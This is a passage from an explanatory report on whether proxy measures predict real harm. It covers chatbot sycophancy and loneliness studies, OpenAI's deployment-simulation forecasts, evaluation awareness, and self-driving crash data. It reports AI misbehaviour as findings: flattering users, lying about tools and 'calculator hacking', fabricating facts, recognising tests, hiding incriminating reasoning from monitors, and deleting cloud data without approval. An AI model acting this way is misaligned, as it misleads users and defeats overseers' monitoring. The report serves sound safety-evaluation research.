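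Other studies have the same difficulty with cause and effect. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed over 3 million real conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users, and also found that very heavy use went with signs of dependence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, found that sustained use predicted lower wellbeing, partly through less contact with people. But *CoMPASS* (2026) cites studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. The evidence doesn't yet show whether chatbots make the average user more or less lonely.

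In the trial, an evaluator who ranked the three chatbots by how supportive their messages were would have put the text chatbot first. It gave the most empathetic replies and most often reminded people of the value of human connection, yet its users had the worst loneliness and dependence scores at equal use. This suggests that response quality can be a misleading surrogate, but the evidence is limited to three chatbots that differed in other ways too. For example, typing is more private than speaking, so people may have told the text chatbot more.

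### Why satisfied users may be worse off

Developers also judge answers by whether users like them, and this can be a worse guide. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user too much. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an answer that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

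In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the other one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. They did not differ significantly between warm and neutral answers, or between answers people were told came from an AI system and those they were told came from a person.

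Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic chatbot. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that participants in the live experiment rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company choosing between these two chatbots by user ratings would have picked the one that made people less willing to make amends.

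The size of these effects should be interpreted with some caution. The researchers told the sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compares flattery with criticism, and a balanced chatbot might have produced results somewhere in between. The researchers also measured what people said they intended to do minutes later, and nobody checked whether they apologised. In the live experiment, some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

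But the result does show how satisfaction can point in the wrong direction. As a simple model, let u be how useful an answer is and f how much it flatters, and suppose that people enjoy both but that flattery harms them:

satisfaction = u + f

wellbeing = u − f

Suppose a chatbot's usefulness (u) and flattery (f) vary independently across versions, and that user satisfaction is u + f while wellbeing is u − f. The covariance of satisfaction and wellbeing is then Var(u) − Var(f). If the standard deviation is 2 for usefulness and 1 for flattery, the correlation between satisfaction and wellbeing is 0.6, and user ratings are a reasonable guide to wellbeing. If later versions differ mainly in flattery, with the two standard deviations reversed, the correlation is −0.6. A company could therefore validate satisfaction as a measure of wellbeing on its past updates and then be misled by it on later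 ones. Training on user ratings makes this more likely, because it rewards flattery whenever flattery pleases people more easily than usefulness does.

Expert ratings avoid some of this problem, but they also depend on what the experts are asked. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 expert evaluations of answers that language models and online human therapists gave to real patients' questions. The experts often rated the models' answers higher for perceived quality, but they also frequently flagged them for safety problems, such as medical advice the models should not have given. Asking only which answer was better would have missed these problems.

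### Can response quality stand in for wellbeing?

Supporters of response-quality measures can point to clinical knowledge. Suicide-prevention guidelines advise helpers to take the person seriously, keep dangerous means out of reach and connect the person with others. FutureFive's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (2026) quotes the head of the American Psychological Association as saying that social connection is a powerful protective factor. Transluce describes half of the 14 behaviours it scored as clinically validated, with well-understood effects on people in crisis. Supporters can also argue that the chatbot may be the only one in a position to respond. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her case shows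 why a chatbot's answer could matter, though it can't show that a different answer would have saved her.

Better chatbot answers may not reduce harm proportionally. A user who gets a helpline number may ignore it. Someone who dislikes a careful answer may close the app, rephrase the request or move to another chatbot. The finding that people want to return to sycophantic chatbots supports this concern. Rephrasing can also get around safeguards. Transluce found that recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. But some people who leave a chatbot may turn to a friend or a doctor, in which case the measure would understate the benefit.

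Response quality is best supported as a stand-in for users' wellbeing when answers could do immediate damage, such as by encouraging suicide or giving practical help with it. These answers can cause harm directly, and removing them would still help unless many users got similar answers elsewhere. The case is much weaker for dependence, which builds up slowly, and the four-week trial gives some evidence against using the measure there. In the FDA's terms, response quality seems "reasonably likely" to predict benefit in acute crises but is only a candidate surrogate for dependence.

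### The study that would decide it

A developer could settle much of this disagreement by releasing its next safeguard to a randomly chosen half of participants immediately and to the other half some weeks or months later. Researchers would score the chatbot's answers in both groups and regularly measure participants' distress, dependence and contact with other people. With consent, they could also use health records to count episodes of self-harm. They would have to follow all participants, including those who stopped using the chatbot, analyze them in their original groups, and ask which other chatbots they used.

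For distress and dependence, such a study is well within reach. Detecting a difference of d standard deviations with 80% power takes about

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people in each group, or about 1,600 for a tenth of a standard deviation. Phang and colleagues had already linked survey answers to internal user accounts and tracked about 6,000 heavy users for three months, so the technical means exist.

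Self-harm is harder to study. If 1% of users who show signs of suicidal intent would seriously harm themselves within six months, then by the formula for rare harms, a study would need about 4,700 such people per group to detect a halving of that rate, and about 35,000 per group to detect a reduction of a fifth. ChatGPT has enough users for either, but researchers should not ask people for consent in the middle of a crisis. They would have to enrol ordinary users beforehand and wait for some to show these signs. If 0.15% do so in a given week, finding enough people that week for two groups of 4,700 would take over 6 million volunteers. A longer study would need fewer, because different people go through a crisis at different times.

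Ethics also limits what the researchers could compare. They could not give people in crisis a chatbot that they believe to be worse than the current one, so nobody should repeat the sycophancy experiment with people who have delusions. Transluce gives this as a reason for using simulated users, which also let researchers repeat the same conversation with different models. Releasing the update in a random order reduces the problem, since those who wait keep the chatbot they already had. But if the developer has strong evidence that the old version is dangerous, even a short delay is hard to justify, and it should compare two improved versions. The researchers would also have to step in when a participant seemed to be in danger, which would save lives but make the two groups more alike. A short delay gives researchers time to detect changes in distress but not dependence that takes a year to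 develop, and a long delay is acceptable only while there is real doubt about whether the update helps.

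## Pre-release predictions checked against deployed behaviour

Developers usually publish a new model's test scores, but they rarely predict how often it will misbehave in use and then check the prediction. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did both for OpenAI's own models in ChatGPT, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often each new model would give 20 kinds of bad response, and compared the forecasts with the rates after release. They graded responses and did not measure harm to people, so the study covers only the first step from a model's output to injury. That step still needs checking, because a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

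### Why difficult prompts don't predict rates

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. The cards include a test called Challenging Prompts, made up of real conversations that earlier models handled badly. These prompts are useful for finding weaknesses but are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the harassment prompts in the test, while about 63 of every 100,000 replies in ChatGPT broke the harassment policy, a rate about 330 times lower.

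Test results can even move in the opposite direction from deployed behaviour. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to test prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate of such answers in ChatGPT fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. A model can get worse on a few hand-picked conversations while improving on the many others that people have.

### Replaying real conversations

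Williams and colleagues call their alternative deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
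5. After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 comes from its replies to conversations that people had with GPT-5.2. An LLM judge, GPT-5, graded only the last reply in each conversation. Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine mostly cover misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the result of a web search, and for these the judge also read the model's written reasoning.

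The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5 supplied the starting data, so the forecasts cover only the other three. The researchers left out business accounts, coding products, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, and used only data from people who let OpenAI train on their chats, so the rates describe ordinary chat among those users.

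### The direction of large changes

In 13 cases, the rate of one category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

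The gap between the simulation's 92% and Challenging Prompts' 54% rests on only 13 cases. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where every model had a perfect test score, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven. Nine of the 13 cases come from releases that Williams and colleagues analysed in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was right in all four cases and Challenging Prompts in two.

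Before release, a developer also can't know which rates will change a lot, only which ones the simulation forecasts will. By the published rates, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 comparisons for disallowed content, and the direction was right in ten of those. That record is good overall but worse for GPT-5.2, where the simulation forecast three large falls and none happened. One rate rose by about a quarter and the other two barely moved.

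Williams and colleagues found that their audit for new kinds of misbehaviour would have caught one such behaviour before release. This was "calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1 and in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A single success with a fairly common behaviour is little evidence of what else the audit would catch.

After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. If the audit would detect any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, which is a strong assumption, this result rules out new kinds with a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations, at 95% confidence. A behaviour at that rate would have appeared about 20 times.

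### Forecasting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of forecast and measured rates. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 or 6.7 when the true rate is 10.

Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and these differences persist from one model to the next. The simulation's predictions should therefore be compared with a simple forecast that each rate will stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a log-scale correlation with deployed rates of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both. Most of the simulation's correlation thus comes from stable differences between categories, which were already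 known from the previous model's rates.

Williams and colleagues had registered a formal test of this comparison. If p is the forecast and q the share of real replies that the judge flagged, the score for one category is

score = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The study therefore provides no evidence that the simulation forecasts rates better overall than assuming no change. OpenAI's announcement and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* both report the results for large changes but leave this one out.

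The table shows some of the successes and failures, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
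| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation very accurately predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its estimate for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. A developer relying on that estimate would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, but it tripled. The simulation also missed a large rise in replies that encourage emotional reliance, one of the harms OpenAI had tried to reduce in 2025.

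The scoring rule gives most of the weight to common behaviours. The simulation's gain on lying about tools and its loss on fabricated facts almost cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of its remaining deficit. The result for extremism, which is rarer but arguably more serious, counts about one-seventieth as much as the result for fabricated facts. A different rule could have changed which method scored best, although the researchers chose this one before seeing the data.

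The simulation had a smaller error than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, compared with 3 of the other 9. Part of this pattern is inevitable, because the more a rate changes, the worse the previous rate is as a forecast.

The simulation's rate forecasts were more accurate than those from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, and the average difference was just significant (p = 0.047). But Challenging Prompts was a weak baseline, because the researchers converted its test scores into rates by fitting a two-parameter line to only three earlier models in each category. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 11.4.

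### When OpenAI fixed its forecasts

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026 and describe this as before the release. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, and the measurement period, scheduled to start seven days after release, began on 12 March. The forecasts may therefore have been registered a day after release, but this hardly matters because nobody could yet have measured the outcome.

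More importantly, the team made the simulation more realistic after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day. They then found and corrected two mistakes. In one, they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the previous rate look like a worse forecast than it was. These are the P values at each stage for the claim that the simulation forecasts better.

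| Version | Against the previous rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made around the time of release did not significantly beat either alternative. The improved forecasts show what a better simulation might have predicted, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release the model. Williams and colleagues disclose this and say that the final comparison with Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmatory.

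### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after the release by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The ratio of forecast to measured rate is then the product of two ratios:

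change in conversations = simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations

simulation error = simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ measured rate on GPT-5.4's conversations

The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the old conversations lead to 1.6 times as much misbehaviour as the new ones, and the simulation misses half of all misbehaviour. The forecast is then 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 times the true rate, so it looks quite accurate even though both errors are large.

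The simulation error caused most of the largest mistakes, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, and they have since changed this. A technical cause is encouraging, because developers can fix their own software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

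The forecasts rely on the same comparability assumption as the surrogate index. The assumption held fairly well here, but the four models were closely related and had similar features. A release that adds a new tool could attract requests absent from the old conversations. Rates also varied widely from week to week under the same model. In the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although OpenAI's system prompt updates may explain some of it. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations.

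Simulation is hardest for agents, which may call hundreds of tools in one task. An unreleased model can't safely use real tools, because it might cause the damage that the developer wants to predict. For 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, the team used another model to simulate the tools' responses. When this model had no extra information, a judge comparing a real and a simulated run picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. When it had the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A realistic simulation can still give inaccurate rates of misbehaviour, but replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 also gave rates close to the real ones.

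### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested how well public conversations could replace it. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. The average prediction error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using OpenAI's own data. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

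Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance. Public conversations can give a rough idea of which problems are common, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two similar models. They may work less well for other companies' models, since WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT. Outsiders would also need the developer's data to check whether a forecast came true.

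### Recognising a test

Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave full transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the same model and asked it whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. In each group of ordinary tests, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated conversations. The tests ranged from competition mathematics and programming to scenarios that tempt a model to scheme. Many had obvious signs of being tests, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the model mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out ChatGPT or seeking help with schoolwork.

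This result shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise these tests when asked, but not that it recognises them unprompted or behaves differently when it does. The researchers therefore also searched the model's reasoning for two kinds of remark.

| | Real conversations | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is undergoing an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Reasons about how it will be graded or monitored | 0.12% | 62% to 76% |

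The model mentioned being evaluated in at most about a quarter of the alignment test samples, although nearly all were recognisable as tests. The researchers found no such remarks in tests of ability, such as mathematics. A model can recognise a test without acting on it, so a detection rate near 100% doesn't make the scores worthless. But a model may also notice a test without mentioning it.

There is some evidence that awareness of being evaluated affects behaviour. LLM judges that read the model's reasoning concluded more often in the alignment tests than in simulated conversations that thoughts about being evaluated had influenced its decision. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues did not change the model's awareness and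 measure its behaviour again, as the anti-scheming researchers tried to do, so their study doesn't show how much lower or higher the scores would have been without it.

A forecast needs the model to suspect a test as often in the simulation as in real use, even if that rate isn't low. The averages of 5.1% and 5.4% suggest that it does, but they come mostly from mundane conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 gave the model a serious opportunity to misbehave, it could suspect a test in all of these risky conversations in the simulation and none of them in real use, and the overall rates would differ by only 0.1 percentage points. Checking for this would require comparing suspicion rates in the risky conversations alone.

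The evaluation company Apollo Research found remarks about alignment testing in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. The newsletter Transformer reports that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, made many more such remarks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

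### Later releases

OpenAI has continued to use the method but has found it difficult to keep checking its accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the simulation "still experimental" and estimates that GPT-5.5 would break the harassment policy in about 56 of every 100,000 replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published less than three months later, estimates 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also forecasts about as much disallowed content overall as from GPT-5.5, with significant changes only in sexual content and mental health, so most of the apparent fall in harassment is probably due to changes in how OpenAI measures it. The company says its simulation had changed too much for a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts. A developer that improves its measure with every release can't build a record of how well the measure predicts unless it also keeps running the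 old version.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared one simulation with another rather than with measured rates. If the simulation misses half of all misbehaviour by both models, the ratio between their simulated rates is still correct, just as a constant gap cancelled out in the job-training forecast. Before the release, OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour, so a developer can use this check to learn before release which forecasts are likely to be less accurate.

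One of these forecasts did come true. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent inside OpenAI, would more often perform seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI's monitoring recorded increases of similar size when employees used the model.

### A judge on both sides of the comparison

The same LLM judge grades the simulated replies and the real ones. This makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses half of the harmful replies both before and after release, the predicted and observed rates can match even though both are half what they should be. Finding such an error would take independent human labels.

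The risk is greatest for misaligned behaviour, because the judge relies on the model's reasoning to detect it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra may well behave better, as other tests in the card also suggest. But some of the drop in flags could be due to Astra leaving this information out, and monitoring that relies on the same reasoning after release would show the same drop.

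Rare behaviour is also out of reach. OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing a single example. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. If w is the share of conversations that a classifier considers risky, then

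overall rate = w × (rate among risky conversations) + (1 − w) × (rate among the rest)

Suppose that 1% of conversations are risky and that nearly all failures occur in them. Replaying a million risky conversations would then produce about as many failures as replaying 100 million random ones. OpenAI has since described a sampling method called LASER that uses classifiers and reasoning models to find conversations worth evaluating. The correction fails if the classifier labels dangerous conversations as harmless, and a careful attacker would try to write conversations that it mislabels this way.

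### Using the method on a safeguard

Like other comparisons of whole models, the study doesn't estimate the effect of any safety intervention. The forecasts in the GPT-5.5 card also cover the model alone, without the filters between it and users. But a developer could easily adapt the method by replaying the same conversations with and without a new filter. The difference would be the filter's effect on the next reply to real user requests.

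The simulation stops after one response, so the prediction would not include what people do next, such as rewording the request or turning to another tool. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts, but they were forecasting ordinary chat, not the behaviour of people blocked by a new filter.

One OpenAI result concerns an intervention more directly. After incidents with a long-running agent, OpenAI built tests from the failures, and it reports that improving the model on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. Trial-level surrogacy requires this kind of evidence, but this is a single case and the outcome is again the model's behaviour.

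All of these checks come from the company that built the models, chose the categories and holds the data. Its researchers published an unfavourable main result and their own mistakes, which is a reason to take the figures seriously. However, no independent replication appears to exist, and no other laboratory seems to have published both forecasts of this kind and the rates it later measured. The closest outside work is LURE, a set of scheming tests that its creator, Igor Ivanov, says models can't distinguish from real use. If so, the tests would avoid the problem of models recognising an evaluation, but measurements after release would still be needed to show whether they predict behaviour.

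## Near misses as predictors of accidents

OpenAI could compare its forecasts only with how its models behaved, because nobody counts the injuries that chatbot replies cause. Operators of self-driving cars in the United States, however, must report crashes to the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and police records show how often human drivers crash. Researchers can therefore use real injuries from crashes to test whether milder events predict severe ones. The mildest are near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't.

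### How many miles are enough?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, a fleet can claim with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than F after driving n miles without a death, where

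n = ln(1 − 0.95) ÷ ln(1 − F)

With F = 0.0000000109, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Testing for less severe outcomes takes far fewer miles because they are more common.

| Miles needed to show that the cars are | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
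| 20% better than human drivers (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could demonstrate a low death rate by test-driving before it released its cars. They were right that release would have to come first. Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports that the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, but Waymo accumulated those miles by running a taxi service.

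That total is close to 275 million but too small to support strong conclusions about deaths. Average human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would occur by luck about one time in 20.

The 11 billion miles are needed only if the cars are slightly safer than human drivers. If they reduce deaths by 80%, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles. But the formula uses a normal approximation, which they recommend only for more than 30 events. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) also criticises its use with low crash numbers. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, with at most two deaths allowed over that distance. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo had passed 220 million miles by March. At roughly 50 million more a quarter, it would reach 580 million in about a year and a half. Detecting a 20% reduction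 would take it more than 50 years.

These estimates also depend on the human death rate in the places where the cars drive. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026), Waymo found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. If human drivers in a company's cities have half the national death rate, the company needs twice as many miles.

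### What Waymo's crash counts can show

For injuries, Waymo has plenty of data. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences it publishes.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The injury estimate has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found an 80% reduction after only 7.1 million miles. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and analyzed 11 types of crash separately. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

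There are now enough miles to study serious injuries too, if they are pooled with deaths, as Waymo does. The pooled count is three crashes, compared with a human figure of 58. That is a reduction of about 85% to 99% if the human figure is treated as exact. The pooled figure doesn't show the effect on deaths alone, because serious injuries outnumber deaths and could largely determine the result.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Waymo must report even minor contact, but people don't report about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, which is still large. The results also apply only to the roads Waymo uses, and the human figures exclude freeways.

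Other companies' cars may have very different records. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, explain that federal crash reports don't include mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a company's crash rate unless it releases its mileage. As of December 2025, they knew of only one company, their employer Waymo, that had released enough data for a rigorous analysis. A company with a worse record would have less reason to publish.

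### Heinrich's ratio

If minor crashes reliably predicted serious ones, nobody would have to wait for hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The classic argument that they do comes from Herbert Heinrich, who studied American insurance records in the 1930s. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* reports that, of the 550,000 accidents behind his argument, 1,666 caused a major injury or death, 48,334 caused a minor injury and the rest caused none, a ratio of 1 to 29 to 300.

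People use the ratio to claim that the number of minor accidents predicts the number of major ones. They also use it to claim that reducing minor accidents will reduce major ones, which *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* describes as the theory's lesson for safety managers. This second claim requires the two kinds of accident to share causes, and the ratio alone can't establish that they do.

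Waymo's data allow a test of both claims. The first holds up quite well among human drivers. They have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, and 3.9 times as many serious ones. There are between 17 and 20 injury crashes for each serious crash in four of Waymo's five areas, and about 29 in Atlanta. Applying San Francisco's ratio to the injury crash rate in Los Angeles gives an almost exact estimate of the serious crash rate there.

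The ratio changes when software replaces the human driver. Across all five areas, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for each serious one. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would imply about ten serious crashes, 3.4 times the three that occurred. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the human ratio still applied. An evaluator relying on injury crashes would have correctly concluded that Waymo's cars are safer but underestimated by how much.

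The types of crash that Waymo avoids probably explain this. The last column below uses airbag deployments as a rough measure of each type's severity.

| Type of crash | Injury crashes expected with human drivers | Waymo's injury crashes | Airbag crashes per 100 injury crashes, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 75 |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 60 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 34 |

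Waymo's cars have almost eliminated single-vehicle and intersection crashes, which are often severe, but have only about halved the milder front-to-rear crashes. Minor and serious crashes therefore have partly different causes, and the software has had more effect on the causes of serious ones.

Another intervention could have the opposite pattern. Suppose an update to a human driver's car halves front-to-rear crashes but increases intersection crashes by 15%. Based on the human figures, we would expect 24 fewer injury crashes and about eight more crashes with an airbag deployment. This would be another example of the surrogate paradox, because total injury crashes would fall while the more violent crashes became more common.

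Heinrich's theory may still hold for some kinds of accidents. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* cites a statistical study that supports it for accidents at work, but also cites critics who blame major accidents on poor management. The ratio is not constant, however. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes a later version with 10 minor injuries for each major one, about a third of Heinrich's figure.

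Using the ratio without checking it can also create data that nobody observed. The foundry study infers 29 minor-injury accidents and 300 harmless ones from one known explosion. A foundry might instead have many burns and no explosions, or an explosion with hardly any warning.

### Events without a crash

Near misses are more common than even minor crashes, so engineers have looked for ways to measure them. The best-known measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction:

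time to collision = distance between them ÷ speed at which the distance is closing

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 30 metres behind one travelling at 10. The gap closes at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the rear car doesn't brake until the gap is 8 metres, the time to collision falls to 0.8 seconds.

A short time to collision doesn't always mean great danger. Two cars one second from colliding can be closing at 2 metres per second in a car park or at 20 on a main road, and the second collision would involve about 100 times as much energy. A long time can also be misleading. A car two metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision until the car in front brakes.

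Hard braking is easier to record because this takes only a sensor in the car. But it may be the right response to a child running into the road, and a system that failed to detect the child would record no braking. Braking hard to avoid a crash in front can also cause one behind. A developer that trained its software to brake gently could therefore improve its score on this measure while making the car more dangerous.

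Simulated crashes avoid some of these problems because a dangerous situation can run to its end. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a test track. It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for, and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Even if their tests made driving ten times as dangerous as it really is, the system would still crash about 100 times as often as a person. Simulation is therefore good at identifying very unsafe systems, but it is much less useful for showing that a system is 20% safer than people, because a small error in how the simulated traffic behaves could reverse the result.

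### Why disengagement counts mislead

Companies have also counted disengagements, moments when the human operator of a test car takes control or the system hands control back. People often treat a low count as a sign of safe software, but it also depends on where the car drives and how cautious the operator is. What matters is how many of these events would have ended in a crash:

prevented crashes per mile = disengagements per mile × share that would have ended in a crash

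Suppose company A has ten disengagements per 10,000 miles, and 1% of them would have ended in a crash if the operator had not taken over. Company B has two per 10,000 miles, but 10% of them would have ended in a crash. B has a fifth as many disengagements, yet its operators prevent twice as many crashes (0.2 per 10,000 miles, compared with 0.1).

Company B could look even better by telling its operators to wait longer before they intervene. Disengagements would fall without any change to the software, and crashes might rise. Kalra and Paddock mention a better approach, in which developers reconstruct each disengagement and assess what the car would have done alone. This estimates the share in the formula, although it relies on the developer's own simulation.

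### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

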